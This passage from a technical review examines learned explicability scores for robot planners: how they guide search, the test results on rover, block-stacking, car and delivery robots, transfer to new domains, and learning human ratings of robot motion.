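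A score doesn't have to be exact to pick the most explicable plan from a set of candidates. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a score that ranks all candidates correctly is optimal for best-of-N selection, in which a program generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. A labeler that ranked plans correctly but squeezed all its scores into the range from 0.8 to 0.9 would therefore still pick the right plan. But if the planner also weighed cost, the squeezed scores would make it accept too little extra cost for a more explicable plan.

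### Guiding the search

Zhang and colleagues also built the score into the Fast Forward (FF) planner and called the result FF-EXPD. At each point in the search, FF-EXPD works out every state that the robot could reach with one more action. It then does the following for each of these states:

1. It makes a relaxed plan for the remaining actions.
2. It joins the actions so far to the relaxed plan, and the CRF labels the whole sequence.
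3. It calculates explicability and predictability from the labels.
4. It combines them with the cost of the relaxed plan into one number, the heuristic value.

If the lowest new value is lower than the best value so far, FF-EXPD continues from the state with that value and discards all other states waiting to be explored. Otherwise, it adds all the new states to the waiting list. It returns the first plan that reaches the goal. Zhang and colleagues don't specify how to combine the three numbers in the last step or report the formula they used.

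The labels for the relaxed plan are less reliable than those for the actions planned so far. A relaxed plan may be impossible to carry out, so the CRF gets only the descriptions of its actions, without the facts that would be true after each one.

The relaxed plan can also leave out the actions that people find odd, because FF makes it by ignoring the facts that actions remove. If the rover drives from location 4 to location 1, the relaxed plan treats it as being at both, so the rover never has to drive back to 4. A drive like that was the one the annotator found inexplicable. FF-EXPD may therefore overrate a partial plan that will later force the rover to double back.

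### Searching past the first plan

The first plan a search finds may not be the most explicable, because a plan's score can rise or fall with each new action. For example, a planner that always extends the partial plan with the highest score so far might finish plan A, where people would accept two of the three actions, before plan B, where they would accept all but the first of the five actions.

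| Actions so far | Score of plan A | Score of plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2/3 (goal reached) | 2/3 |
| 4 | | 3/4 |
| 5 | | 4/5 (goal reached) |

The planner finishes plan A first because plan B starts with a score of 0. If it stops there, it returns plan A, which scores 2/3, and misses plan B, which scores 4/5. FF-EXPD also uses a guess about the remaining actions, which helps, but it can still discard the start of the better plan.

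Kulkarni and colleagues handle this with reconciliation search, which they built into the Fast Downward planner. As in the example, the search extends the most promising partial plan, but it continues after reaching the goal. To score a partial plan, it measures the distances between the robot's actions so far and the actions expected under the mental model for reaching the same state, and the regression turns these distances into a predicted score. It drops any partial plan whose cost exceeds a fixed bound. When no partial plans remain, it returns the complete plan with the highest score.

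The bound replaces the weight α from the original objective. If each action in the example costs 1, a bound of 4 excludes plan B and a bound of 5 includes it. Cost doesn't affect the choice among plans within the bound, so with a bound of 20, the search would select a plan that costs 20 and scores 0.91 over one that costs 10 and scores 0.90.

Kulkarni and colleagues intend the search to generate every plan that stays within the bound and never returns to an earlier state. This rules out the crudest padding, such as driving back and forth without changing anything. But their printed algorithm may miss some plans. When it reaches a state it has already explored, it explores that state again only if it scores higher than the state just before it. The search can therefore lose a plan whose score dips at that point, even if later actions would have raised it again.

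### Results for the simulated rover

In the rover tests, Zhang and colleagues gave the rover hidden goals, which were extra locations it had to visit without the observer knowing. These visits made its plans look erratic. The rule that stood in for a human annotator used only the public goal, so it left many of the detours unlabeled.

The plan selection test used 50 generated public goals for each level of difficulty, defined as the maximum number of hidden goals, from 1 to 6. Each public goal came with 20 plans, each serving a different set of hidden goals. A CRF trained on 1,900 samples chose one of the 20 plans, and a baseline chose one at random. The labeling rule then scored both choices.

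With at most one hidden goal, the CRF and random choice did about equally well. The gap widened as the cap on hidden goals rose, because the random choices got worse faster than the CRF's. The difference in explicability was significant at the 0.001 level in almost every other setting. When the CRF chose by predictability instead, the difference was significant at the 0.01 level only for caps of 3, 5 and 6.

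Random choice is a weak baseline here. Unlabeled detours also make a plan longer, so choosing the shortest of the 20 plans would probably have avoided many of them without a learned model.

Zhang and colleagues then compared FF-EXPD with ordinary FF in six trials of 100 problems each, with up to six hidden locations. A heuristic that used only explicability raised explicability significantly in all six trials and had a smaller effect on predictability. A heuristic that used only predictability significantly raised both measures. They reported plan lengths for this second version:

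| Trial | FF, average actions | FF-EXPD, average actions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 24.0 | 26.3 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 24.1 | 25.2 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 23.9 | 24.0 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 5.9% |
| 6 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 11.6% |

All rover actions have the same cost, so these increases are also increases in cost. Zhang and colleagues put the extra cost at about 10%, but the average over the six trials is 6.5%. They don't give plan lengths for the heuristic that used explicability, so its extra cost is unknown.

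The comparison favors FF-EXPD because it includes only problems for which the CRF scored FF's plan below 0.85. Almost any other planner will tend to look better on problems chosen because FF did badly on them. As in the rescue-robot test, it's also unclear whether the CRF both guided FF-EXPD and scored its plans.

### The block-stacking test

The block-stacking test is the most direct evidence that people find FF-EXPD's plans more explicable. The robot had to build towers of three to five blocks. Lifting a heavy block had a higher action cost than lifting a light one, though the two looked identical. In one problem, a heavy block stood on the left side of the table. The cost-optimal plan left it there and stacked two light blocks on it. FF-EXPD's plan moved the heavy block, which had a higher cost but looked more natural to people who thought all the blocks were the same.

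Zhang and colleagues filmed the robot carrying out two plans for each of eight problems, one from FF-EXPD and one from a cost-optimal planner. Each of the 13 participants labeled the actions in all 16 videos and rated every plan from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Cost-optimal planner | FF-EXPD |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that people labeled "building tower" | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Average explicability score | 0.78 | 0.98 |
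| Average rating | 6.92 | 9.65 |
| Cronbach's alpha between scores and ratings | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The differences in score and rating were both significant in a paired t-test (p < 0.001). Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the test treated all 104 pairs of plans as independent. If it did, the result would look more certain than it is, because the pairs came from only 13 people and eight problems. But an increase from 6.92 to 9.65 on a ten-point scale is large enough that the conclusion probably holds either way.

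Cronbach's alpha indicates how consistent several measures are with each other. For two measures on a common scale, it equals 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between them. The correlation between scores and ratings was therefore about 0.64 for FF-EXPD's plans and 0.50 for the cost-optimal ones. At a correlation of 0.50, the share of labeled actions accounts for only a quarter of the variation in ratings. Some of the rest is probably noise, but people may also have cared about how strange an action was, which the share doesn't measure.

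These figures compare people's labels with the same people's ratings. Zhang and colleagues also set out to check whether the CRF's labels agreed with people's labels, but they don't report how often the two agreed on individual actions. High agreement alone wouldn't show that the CRF had learned anything, because a labeler that marked every action "building tower" would agree with people on 97.3% of the actions in FF-EXPD's plans and 77.8% of those in the cost-optimal plans. A more useful test would be whether the CRF leaves the same actions unlabeled as people do.

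### The car and the delivery robot

Kulkarni and colleagues tested reconciliation search on 13 driving problems, with ten people judging the plans. Its plans got higher explicability scores than the cost-optimal plans on all 13. Kulkarni and colleagues report no significance test, but if neither kind of plan were better, this result would happen about once in 8,000 tries.

On six of the 13 problems, the more explicable plan cost no more than the optimal one. This can happen when only the order of the actions in the optimal plan is wrong, as with the late turn signal. The more explicable plan cost more on the other seven. Kulkarni and colleagues had set a high cost bound so that the search would cover the most explicable plans, and a tighter bound might have reduced the extra cost.

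The delivery test had eight problems and nine participants. The more explicable plans again got higher scores, but this time none of them was optimal. In one problem's explicable plan, the robot carried the drink and the device on separate trips instead of together, so the higher scores may partly reflect approval of a careful robot.

The scores and costs for both robots appear only in graphs, without exact values, so it's hard to say how much explicability the robots gained for each unit of extra cost.

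In an early version of the car study, Kulkarni and colleagues compared people's individual labels with the hand-written mental model and found a match of about 72.3%. They considered this a good approximation, though it leaves more than a quarter of the labels unexplained. The comparison also tests the mental model rather than the regression that predicts scores.

### A baseline that ignores the observer

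In all three tests with people, the baseline planner minimized cost under the robot model and ignored the observer. The results are therefore good evidence that taking the observer into account makes plans more explicable, but weaker evidence that the robot needs a learned score to do this.

In the block-stacking test, a simple planner that gave all blocks the same weight might have worked as well as one using the learned score. People couldn't tell heavy blocks from light ones, so they would probably expect the plan with the fewest actions, which is the plan this simple planner would look for. Ordinary FF would also have been a useful comparison, because FF-EXPD and the cost-optimal planner differ in how they search as well as in whether they use the score.

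The obvious baseline for the car and the delivery robot would be a planner that picks the plan with the smallest sum of the three plan distances. It would use the hand-written mental model but no ratings from people. If its plans scored as high as those from reconciliation search, the regression would be unnecessary. Hanni and Zhang used a stronger baseline in their taxi study, the schedule expected in light traffic, but they did not learn a score from labels.

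The choice of problems also affects the size of the gain. Zhang and colleagues generated block-stacking test problems only for cases where an inexplicable plan was likely. That makes sense for a first test, because two planners can't be compared when they return the same plan. But in 19 of their 23 training problems, the cost-optimal plan was also the most explicable. If everyday problems resemble the training problems, the average gain would be much smaller than 2.73 rating points.

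### Exploiting errors in the score

A planner that looks for high predicted scores will favor plans that the model overrates. Suppose people would give each of 20 plans a score of 0.7, and the model's predictions are off by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest prediction will be about 0.89 on average, so the robot may choose a less efficient plan even though people would find it no more explicable than the others.

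The result is worse if the overrated plans are also bad ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for a small invented set of outputs, where the score overrates two rare, poor outputs. Without selection, the average true reward is 0.31. Choosing the highest-scoring of n candidates raises it to about 0.68 at first, because small samples seldom contain the overrated outputs. As n grows toward 4,096, the worst of them appears in nearly every sample, and the true reward falls toward 0.10.

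If the model badly overrates 1% of the plans within the cost bound, a random set of 20 has an 18% chance of containing at least one of them. Reconciliation search is designed to generate every plan within the bound, so it would almost certainly find them. A more thorough search therefore helps only if the learned score is also accurate for unusual plans.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured this effect in simulated robots whose scorer had learned from people's choices between pairs of short clips. At every step, the planner tried 256 random variations on the movements of a controller that imitates demonstrations. It then averaged them, giving more weight to variations with higher predicted scores. A hard search puts nearly all the weight on the top-scoring variation, while a gentle search spreads it more evenly. The planner had a perfect simulation of the robot, so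 the errors came from the scorer rather than from mispredicting the effects of the robot's movements.

In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. The return in the table is the simulator's own measure of how well the arm did:

| Method | Average return | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating controller, no search | 898 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard search, perfect scorer | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
| Gentle search, scorer from human labels | 851 | 20 of 20 |
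| Hard search, scorer from human labels | 216 | 0 of 20 |

The scorer in the last two rows learned from 300 pairs labeled by one of the researchers. It predicted 97% of held-out labels correctly, yet under hard search the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. Much of this failure seems to come from 55 pairs that the researcher couldn't tell apart. When all 300 pairs were labeled by true return instead, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. A planner mostly compares plans that are nearly the same, so it depends on distinctions that people find hard to make.

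Simple selection also failed when the scorer was trained on 500 computer-labeled pairs, as choosing the best of 16 actions gave worse results than taking one action at random. With 2,000 pairs, choosing the best helped for every number of candidates tested. A learned score doesn't always fail with few labels, though. In another task, opening a window, hard search improved the return at every number of labels tested.

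Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on the damage. If a planner picks the top-scoring plan out of N, then

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ · √(N − 1)

Here the gain is the chosen plan's score minus the average score of all N plans, and σ is the standard deviation of the model's errors across those plans. Suppose the best of 20 plans has a predicted score of 0.95, the average prediction is 0.80, and σ is 0.05. The predicted gain is 0.15, but the last term is about 0.22, so the chosen plan could be 0.07 worse than average. If the planner instead picks at random among the top five, √(N − 1) becomes √(20/5 − 1), and the last term shrinks to about 0.09. If those five have an average prediction of 0.90, the gain is at least 0.01 on average. These are worst cases, and ordinary errors would reduce the gain less.

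A related problem arises when a planner relies on a learned model of what its actions will do. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran a planner for 30 rounds on a navigation task and carried out its plan after every round. The predicted cost kept falling, but the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and dropped to 0.39 by the end. Explicable planners avoid this error when the robot model describes the effects of actions correctly, but they are still subject to errors in the learned score.

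### Testing explicable planners for exploitation

The tests with people show no clear sign that the planners exploited errors in the learned scores. If FF-EXPD had found plans that only the CRF rated highly, people would not have accepted 97.3% of their actions. Reconciliation search explores far more plans, and people still gave its plans higher scores than the cost-optimal ones. But FF-EXPD stops at its first plan, which limits how many errors it can find, and all three domains are small. Kulkarni and colleagues also don't compare the predicted scores of the final plans with the scores people gave them, so we can't tell how much the regression overestimated those scores.

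Reconciliation search would make a direct test easy because it produces a series of complete plans for the same problem. Kulkarni and colleagues show that the predicted score rises and falls from one solution to the next, while the best score so far improves as the search continues. Researchers could show people each new best plan, as Tian and colleagues did when they carried out the plan from every round. If people's scores stopped rising while the predictions kept going up, the search would have begun to exploit errors in the learned score.

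An accuracy check on random plans could easily miss this. One of Bakshi and Bose's drawer scorers predicted 88% of held-out labels correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the plans the planner was comparing. For selection from a fixed set of candidates, *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a separate audit set to estimate how true quality changes with a candidate's rank. For a robot, this would mean asking people about the plans with the highest predicted scores.

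People's labels for those plans could also improve the score. In the drawer task, Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on movements the planner had chosen, and the average return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Zhang and colleagues trained their block-stacking labeler on plans they had written by hand, and Kulkarni and colleagues trained their regression on plans made before the score existed. Neither group reports adding labels for the plans their score-guided planners produced, though this would take little work because there are only a few dozen plans to label.

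## Does a learned score hold for new tasks and domains?

A learned explicability score is useful only if it works for plans that nobody has labeled. Those plans can differ from the training plans in four ways:

| What is new | Example | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Another route to the same storage area | None reported separately |
| The problem | A taller tower of blocks | Rover, block-stacking robot, car, delivery robot, rescue robot |
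| The size of the gap between robot model and mental model | A rover with six hidden goals instead of three | Rover only |
| The domain | A score learned from driving, used for deliveries | None |

A robot that does the same job every day may only need scores for new plans. A household robot that takes new orders also has to handle new problems and new misunderstandings, and its owner would probably rather not label plans again for every kind of chore.

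### The rover prediction test

Zhang and colleagues tested new problems together with more hidden goals, which are extra stops that the observer doesn't know about, in their simulated rover domain. They trained a CRF on 1,000 plans with one to three hidden goals, then tested it on 100 plans, varying the maximum number of hidden goals from one to six. A rule, not people, supplied all the labels, including the "true" scores in the test.

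The predicted scores were generally between 50% and 150% of the true ones, for both explicability and predictability. For example, a plan with a true score of 0.6 could get a predicted score anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9.

This range is so wide that a program could stay within it without learning anything. If it gave every plan a score of 0.5, its predictions would be between 50% and 150% of the true score whenever the true score was at least 1/3. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the test that their approach is effective, but they don't compare it with a constant score.

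The features are a likely cause of the errors. Disagreement between annotators can't explain them, because the rule always gives the same label in the same situation. The rule chooses a subgoal by checking whether the rover is getting closer to a target, while the CRF's features are single facts such as "rover at 4" and "storage at 3". Driving to location 4 is progress if the storage area is next to it, but a detour if the storage area is across the grid. A CRF that adds up separate weights for the two facts can't represent this. The features in the worked example also leave out which locations the rover has to observe, so a CRF with only those features couldn't reliably identify which drives serve OBSERVE.

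A predicted score can also be correct when some of the labels behind it are wrong. Suppose the rule leaves the third and fourth actions of a ten-action plan unlabeled, and the CRF leaves the seventh and eighth unlabeled. Both scores are 0.8, so the predicted score is 100% of the true score even though the CRF is wrong about four actions.

### When a wrong score is good enough

Errors this large don't harm a planner that only ranks plans, as long as they are similar for all plans. If every prediction is half the true score, plans with true scores of 0.9 and 0.6 get 0.45 and 0.3, and the planner still picks the better one.

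But the errors can also differ from plan to plan. Within the reported range, the plan with a true score of 0.6 could get 0.9 while the plan with a true score of 0.9 gets 0.45. The range guarantees the right order only if one true score is more than three times the other, which must be rare among plans that a planner would seriously consider.

The rover selection test is better evidence that the CRF can rank plans, because the plans it chose mostly beat randomly chosen ones. But that CRF had nearly twice as many training samples, and a scorer can beat random choice while putting many pairs of plans in the wrong order.

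### More hidden goals

Zhang and colleagues report that the number of hidden goals made little difference to the predictions. But in the selection test, the chosen plans' scores tended to fall as the maximum number of hidden goals rose. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to training the CRF on plans with at most three hidden goals. Some of the fall was unavoidable, because more hidden goals make all 20 candidate plans worse. Training a second CRF on plans with up to six hidden goals would show how much of the fall came from the CRF.

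The step from three hidden goals to six is also smaller than it seems. If the program picked each number from one to six equally often, half of the test plans in the hardest setting had three or fewer hidden goals, like the training plans.

Hidden goals also produce only one kind of odd behavior, the detour. Six hidden goals cause more detours than three, but the CRF has already learned from plans with detours. An observer who wrongly believes that the rover can carry two resources at once would instead be puzzled by a second trip to the storage area. The labeling rule would count that trip as progress, so the test can't show whether the CRF works for this kind of misunderstanding.

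Training and test problems also used grids of the same size, four by four. A five-by-five grid would add nine locations for which the CRF has no weights. If an engineer numbered the locations row by row from 0, location 4 would move from the start of the second row to the end of the first, so some existing names would refer to different places.

### Taller towers

In the block-stacking test, the training plans built towers of three blocks, and the test problems required towers of three to five. Starting with all the blocks on the table, a tower of three takes four actions and a tower of five takes eight. The CRF therefore had to label longer plans, with taller towers than in any training plan.

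The CRF's weights may not suit taller towers. Renaming the blocks gives every "block X is on block Y" fact about the same weight, and the weights are added together. Suppose each such fact adds 0.5 to the fit score for "building". A finished tower of three blocks has two of these facts, which add 1, and a tower of five has four, which add 2. The CRF would then accept odd actions more readily near the top of a tall tower, although nothing in the training plans supports this.

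People accepted nearly all the actions in the explicable planner's test plans, so the extra height probably did little harm. But Zhang and colleagues don't separate the results by height or say how many of the eight towers had more than three blocks. The robot, its actions and the single subgoal, "building tower", also stayed the same. Asking the robot to take a tower apart would be a harder test, because the only available subgoal label would no longer describe the task.

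### What could carry over to a new domain

Kulkarni and colleagues fitted one regression for the car and another for the delivery robot. They tested each on new problems for the same robot, but they don't report testing either on the other robot's plans.

The results give no strong reason to expect one regression to fit both the car and the delivery robot. The decision tree was second-best for the car, but its R² for the delivery robot was only 39.61%, well below AdaBoost's 66.99%. With so few training plans, this difference could be due to chance.

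A CRF trained on rover plans is almost useless for a delivery robot, because its weights are tied to the rover's features and labels. An engineer could replace some of these with more general ones. The labels "explicable" and "inexplicable" make sense in any domain, and so does a feature such as "this action shortened the remaining plan", which the rover's labeling rule already uses. The motion and interaction features that Zhang and colleagues proposed in the preprint, such as the distance to the nearest person, would also keep their meaning. These features have limits, though, because an action can shorten the plan under the robot model for reasons the observer doesn't know. In the darkened room, driving to the window shortens the robot's remaining plan but looks pointless to someone who expects it to close the blinds.

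Plan distances are easier to reuse because a program can calculate them for any two plans. In one simple case, the score equals 1 minus the action distance in every domain. This happens when the robot performs every expected action once and adds one other action, which is the only one people reject. With four expected actions, the action distance is 1/5 and the score is 4/5. With twenty, the action distance is 1/21 and the score is 20/21.

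The state-sequence distance is less reliable across domains because it depends on how many facts an engineer includes in each state. For the car that signals too late, the distance was 0.75 when each state described only the car's position and its signal. If the engineer adds 18 facts that never change, such as the positions of parked cars, the distance falls to about 0.11, although the car does the same thing. A decision tree that splits plans at 0.5 would then put the same plan on a different branch. Leaving out facts that don't change in either plan would solve this problem.

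Two plans can also have the same distances but deserve different scores. For example, people might expect a household robot to switch on a lamp and then stack three books, but it stacks the books first and switches on the lamp afterward. If, in the mental model, the robot needs light before it starts and each book rests on the one before, the three distances are the same as for the late turn signal. Drivers would object to the late signal, but people at home might not mind a robot that works in the dark. A regression trained on the car's plans would predict the same score for both.

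Each new domain also needs a new mental model, which for the car took a questionnaire and much interpretation. Two modelers may describe the same kind of task at different levels of detail, which changes the plan distances too. Kulkarni and colleagues leave models with different levels of detail to future work and note that the existing distances may need rethinking to handle them.

### Tests on unseen tasks

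A study of trust provides a useful precedent for testing a score on unseen tasks. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) asked 32 people how much they trusted a robot to do particular tasks, before and after they watched it succeed or fail at two others. The study used 12 household tasks and 12 driving tasks. For each domain, the researchers held out all the ratings for one task, trained models on the other 11, and repeated this for every task. The models received each task's description as word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words.

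| Prediction method | Average error, household | Average error, driving |
|---|---|---|
| The same trust score every time | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| Uses the robot's successes and failures, ignores the task | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Also uses the task description (best model) | 0.156 | 0.163 |

The errors are on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model was much better than a constant score, but about two thirds of its advantage for household tasks, and half for driving, required no information about the task. A test of explicability scores should therefore include a similarly simple baseline, such as a prediction from the plan's length alone.

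The held-out tasks also resembled tasks in the training data. When Soh and colleagues held out "pick and place a lemon", the model could still learn from the same task with an apple. The model could be badly wrong about tasks very different from those it was trained on. For example, it predicted a trust score of 0.83 for the robot's ability to "navigate to the moon". The researchers ran the household and driving experiments separately, so they didn't test transfer between domains.

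No learned explicability score seems to have had even this kind of test in 2025 or 2026. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) predict how competent a mobile robot seems and how clear its intentions are. They test their model on new people, but the robot's task is always to guide someone through a warehouse. Their data set also contains ratings of how surprising the robot was, which would be closer to explicability, but they left these out because surprise can be good or bad.

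Research on reward models, which score a robot's behavior so that the robot can learn from the scores, has gone further with multiple tasks. *CLIFT* (2026) trains one reward model on labels from all its tasks, because ideas of smoothness and safety should carry over from one task to another, but the model then scores the same tasks it was trained on. *Robometer* (2026) tests a reward model on data sets unlike its training data, and separately reports how well the scores follow progress on a task and how well they rank whole attempts. Both reward models measure how well a robot does its task, and a robot can do a task well in a way that nobody expects.

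### A test across domains

Testing whether explicability scores transfer would require people to answer the same question about plans from several domains. Six domains with ten problems each and five plans per problem would give 300 plans. With four annotators per plan and eight plans per annotator, as in the car study, this would take 150 people. The five plans for each problem should include the cost-optimal plan, an expected plan and one from a score-guided planner, since such a planner may find plans whose scores are too high.

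The researchers would then test the score on new problems by holding out all the plans for a problem, and test transfer between domains by holding out a whole domain and training on the other five. They should also compare the regression with the plain sum of the three plan distances. If the regression is no more accurate than that sum in the held-out domain, the labels from the other five didn't help there.

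Researchers should report both ranking and calibration. *Position* (2026), a paper on robot reward models, measures ranking by checking whether the model puts pairs of attempts at the same task in the same order as people did, using only pairs that people scored differently. Five plans for a problem give up to ten such pairs. If a model is well calibrated, plans with a predicted score of about 0.8 also get about 0.8 from people on average.

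Ranking accuracy and average error can each mislead when used alone. Suppose people give four plans scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A model that predicts half of each score ranks all the plans correctly, but its average error is 0.375. A model that gives every plan 0.75 has an average error of only 0.10, but it doesn't help a planner choose between the plans.

Poor results on the two measures also need different remedies. If a score ranks plans well in a new domain but is too low or too high, labels for a few plans may be enough to rescale it. If the ranking is poor as well, the new domain needs more labels of its own. Researchers could add these labels ten plans at a time and compare the resulting score with one trained only on the new domain, to see how many fewer labels are needed when data from other domains is included. Six domains would give only six such comparisons, so a small average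 reduction in labels would not be convincing.

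## Can judgments of robot motion be learned in the same way?

A program can learn from people's judgments of motion, but labels on single actions don't work because a continuous movement, such as an arm reaching for a bottle, has no natural list of actions. Researchers could cut the movement into pieces for people to judge. The share of accepted pieces would then depend on the cuts, just as a plan's score depends on how finely an engineer divides it into actions. Studies of motion mostly avoid this problem by asking for one judgment of a whole movement or a short clip.

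The features also change. The rover's labeler used facts such as "rover at 4", but a program that scores motion uses measurements such as speed, smoothness and distance from people. For example, *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) measures a robot's unnecessary turning per meter traveled and its average acceleration, which reflects sudden changes of speed.

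### Do people expect the same movement?

Kulkarni and colleagues assume that people all expect a robot to go straight where it can. If they do, their mental model stays the same from task to task, and a program can easily measure how far a movement departs from it. Researchers might then not need people's labels.

The best support for this assumption comes from Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*. They showed 200 online participants a simulated robot that had to visit five or six targets on a flat square. Participants saw the first zero, one or two stops and predicted the order of the rest. A simple model in which people consider shorter routes more likely predicted how often participants would be right in each situation, with a correlation of 0.87. The researchers set the model's only free parameter in advance, without fitting it to participants'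 answers.

This figure probably makes people's expectations look more uniform than they are. Participants first practiced finding the quickest route themselves, which may have taught them to expect it. The correlation also combines situations with different numbers of stops left. Five targets can be visited in 120 orders at the start but only six after two stops, so any sensible model would predict more correct answers later.

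People have less clear expectations of how a robot arm will move. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa asked 25 online participants to imagine how HERB, a robot with seven joints in each arm, would reach for a bottle. Participants described the movement they expected, then watched three videos and chose the one that matched it. They picked HERB's actual movement only 62% of the time, though that was well above the 33% expected from guessing.

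HERB's movements were efficient, in the sense that they minimized a cost. Part of this cost was a penalty for coming close to obstacles. The rest depended on how fast each joint moved:

efficiency cost = ∫ (w₁ · v₁² + … + w₇ · v₇²) dt

Here v₁ to v₇ are the speeds of the seven joints and w₁ to w₇ are their weights. In the first experiment all the weights were equal. In a second, Dragan and Srinivasa lowered the weights for the shoulder and raised them for the wrist, so the arm used its shoulder more than a person would.

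The weights can change which motion is efficient. Suppose the arm has two joints and can reach the bottle in one second by turning its shoulder 1 unit and its wrist 2 units, or by turning only its shoulder 3 units. With equal weights and steady speeds, the costs are 1 + 4 = 5 and 9, so the arm uses both joints. With a weight of 0.5 for the shoulder and 2 for the wrist, the costs are 8.5 and 4.5, so it uses only the shoulder.

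With the altered weights, participants recognized HERB's movement only 34% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Assuming that people expect efficient motion is therefore not enough to predict how they expect an arm to move. The prediction also depends on which kinds of effort they have in mind, which a program could learn from their judgments.

Measuring the distance between two movements isn't always simple either. A robot that follows the expected path at 0.5 meters per second but starts a second late stays half a meter behind its expected position. If a program compares only the shapes of the paths, the distance is zero. An arm can also move its hand along the expected line while its elbow swings out. Dragan and Srinivasa allowed for this by choosing videos in which either the hand or the elbow differed by at least 0.2 meters.

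### How exposure changes expectations

Between two rounds of the test, participants watched HERB reach for bottles in 13 places on the table. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 77% for the more natural movements and from 34% to 48% for the less natural ones. Even after this training, when one of the videos showed the more natural movement, participants picked it in 48% of their answers and picked the movement they had been watching in only 43%.

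Dragan and Srinivasa repeated the less natural version with 21 and 29 examples, and accuracy was no higher than with 13. It fell with 29, though this may have been chance. In the first experiment, participants also did not improve after exposure on two bottle positions at the limits of the task that they had not seen during training. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) interprets the training partly as repetition and argues that people also need contrasting examples, including movements the robot would not make.

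These results are a problem for a score learned from newcomers' judgments. A household robot's owner may come to expect movements that the original annotators found strange, but only in situations similar to those the owner has seen. The score would need either new labels after some weeks of use or a feature for how often the observer has watched similar movements. Exposure may have less effect than this study found, because participants had taken the same test beforehand and could focus on learning what it covered.

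### When unexpected movement helps

The motion people expect from a robot isn't always the most useful. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues found that people worked more fluently with a robot whose motion made its intent clear than with one that moved as they expected. Motion that shows intent has to depart somewhat from expectations, and in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far it could. People found the robot's goal easier to recognize when the motion stayed within that limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them less confident about the goal.

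Fisac and colleagues found a similar effect when the observer already knew the goal. They chose routes for t-predictability, the probability that an observer who has seen the first t actions can predict all the others. With t = 1, the robot may make an odd first stop so that only one sensible order remains for the rest. Suppose the two best remaining routes after an efficient first stop have costs of 6 and 6.2. Under the model, an observer would expect the better route with probability 0.55. If the two best routes after the odd stop have costs of 7 and 10, that probability is 0.95.

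In a test with physical robots, 12 of 14 participants preferred the robot that planned for t = 1 to one that took the shortest route, and they completed more trials with it. Planning for t = 2 was less popular. Online participants who had seen two stops predicted the rest well, but some called the robot misleading or complained about its "weird starting points". Those starting points would lower an explicability score even though they made the rest of the route easier to predict.

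Fisac and colleagues also derive a version for continuous motion, in which a robot would choose the narrower of two passages because it leaves fewer ways to continue. They did not test this version with people.

### Learning from ratings of a guide robot

The models of motion described so far in this section come from hand-written costs. The largest data set for learning from ratings is SEAN Together, which Qiping Zhang, Vázquez and colleagues used in a 2025 study. Diehl and colleagues, who also used it in their work on a warehouse guide robot, describe how it was collected. Sixty people followed a robot through a virtual warehouse. The simulation paused at random moments, and they rated the robot's competence, the clarity of its intentions and how surprising its behavior was, each from 1 to 5. The data set pairs these ratings with the preceding eight seconds of movement. It has 2,964 samples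 and took months to collect.

The best predictor in the 2025 study was a random forest that used navigation and facial features. Diehl and colleagues compared it with a causal Bayesian network, a model in which an expert draws the links between causes and effects and a program learns the probabilities from data. To predict competence, their model uses four features:

- the robot's angle to the goal at the start
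- its total rotation over the eight seconds
- the way its angle to the goal changes
- the way its distance to the goal changes

The last two features are whole curves. A program sorted the distance curves into 10 groups and the angle curves into 11, by shape. For example, one group contains clips in which the robot approaches the goal, and another contains clips in which it turns away. The groups partially substitute for the missing list of actions, because they reduce continuous motion to a small set of categories. But with four ranges for each of the other two features, there are 1,760 possible combinations, so each has fewer than two samples on average.

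Both models predicted only whether a rating was high (4 or 5) or low (1 to 3). Diehl and colleagues tested them on one person at a time after training on the other 59:

| Rating | Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Random forest | 81.4% | 0.73 |
| Competence | Causal model | 83.5% | 0.78 |
| Clear intentions | Random forest | 75.9% | 0.71 |
| Clear intentions | Causal model | 78.8% | 0.75 |

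F1 combines the share of predicted high ratings that were correct with the share of actual high ratings that the model found. The reported figures imply that a baseline that ignores the robot's movement and always guesses the more common class would be right about 60% of the time for competence and 52% for intention. Both models did better than this, so they learned something that carried over to new people. The causal model's lead of two or three points is less certain, because Diehl and colleagues chose its settings using the same 60 people.

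They also used the model to improve the robot's movement. When it predicts low competence, a program searches for the smallest change with a predicted probability above 0.9 of earning a high rating. The program considers only combinations that occur more than five times in the training data, which helps avoid movements that the model overrates. Forty online viewers rated the original movements 1.96 on average and the new ones 3.59.

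Another 40 people watched clips that the model had wrongly predicted would get low ratings. The followers in the warehouse had rated these movements 4 or 5, but the viewers, who saw them from above, rated them 2.69. The new movements got 3.42. How people rate a motion may therefore depend on where they stand, although the two groups were also different people.

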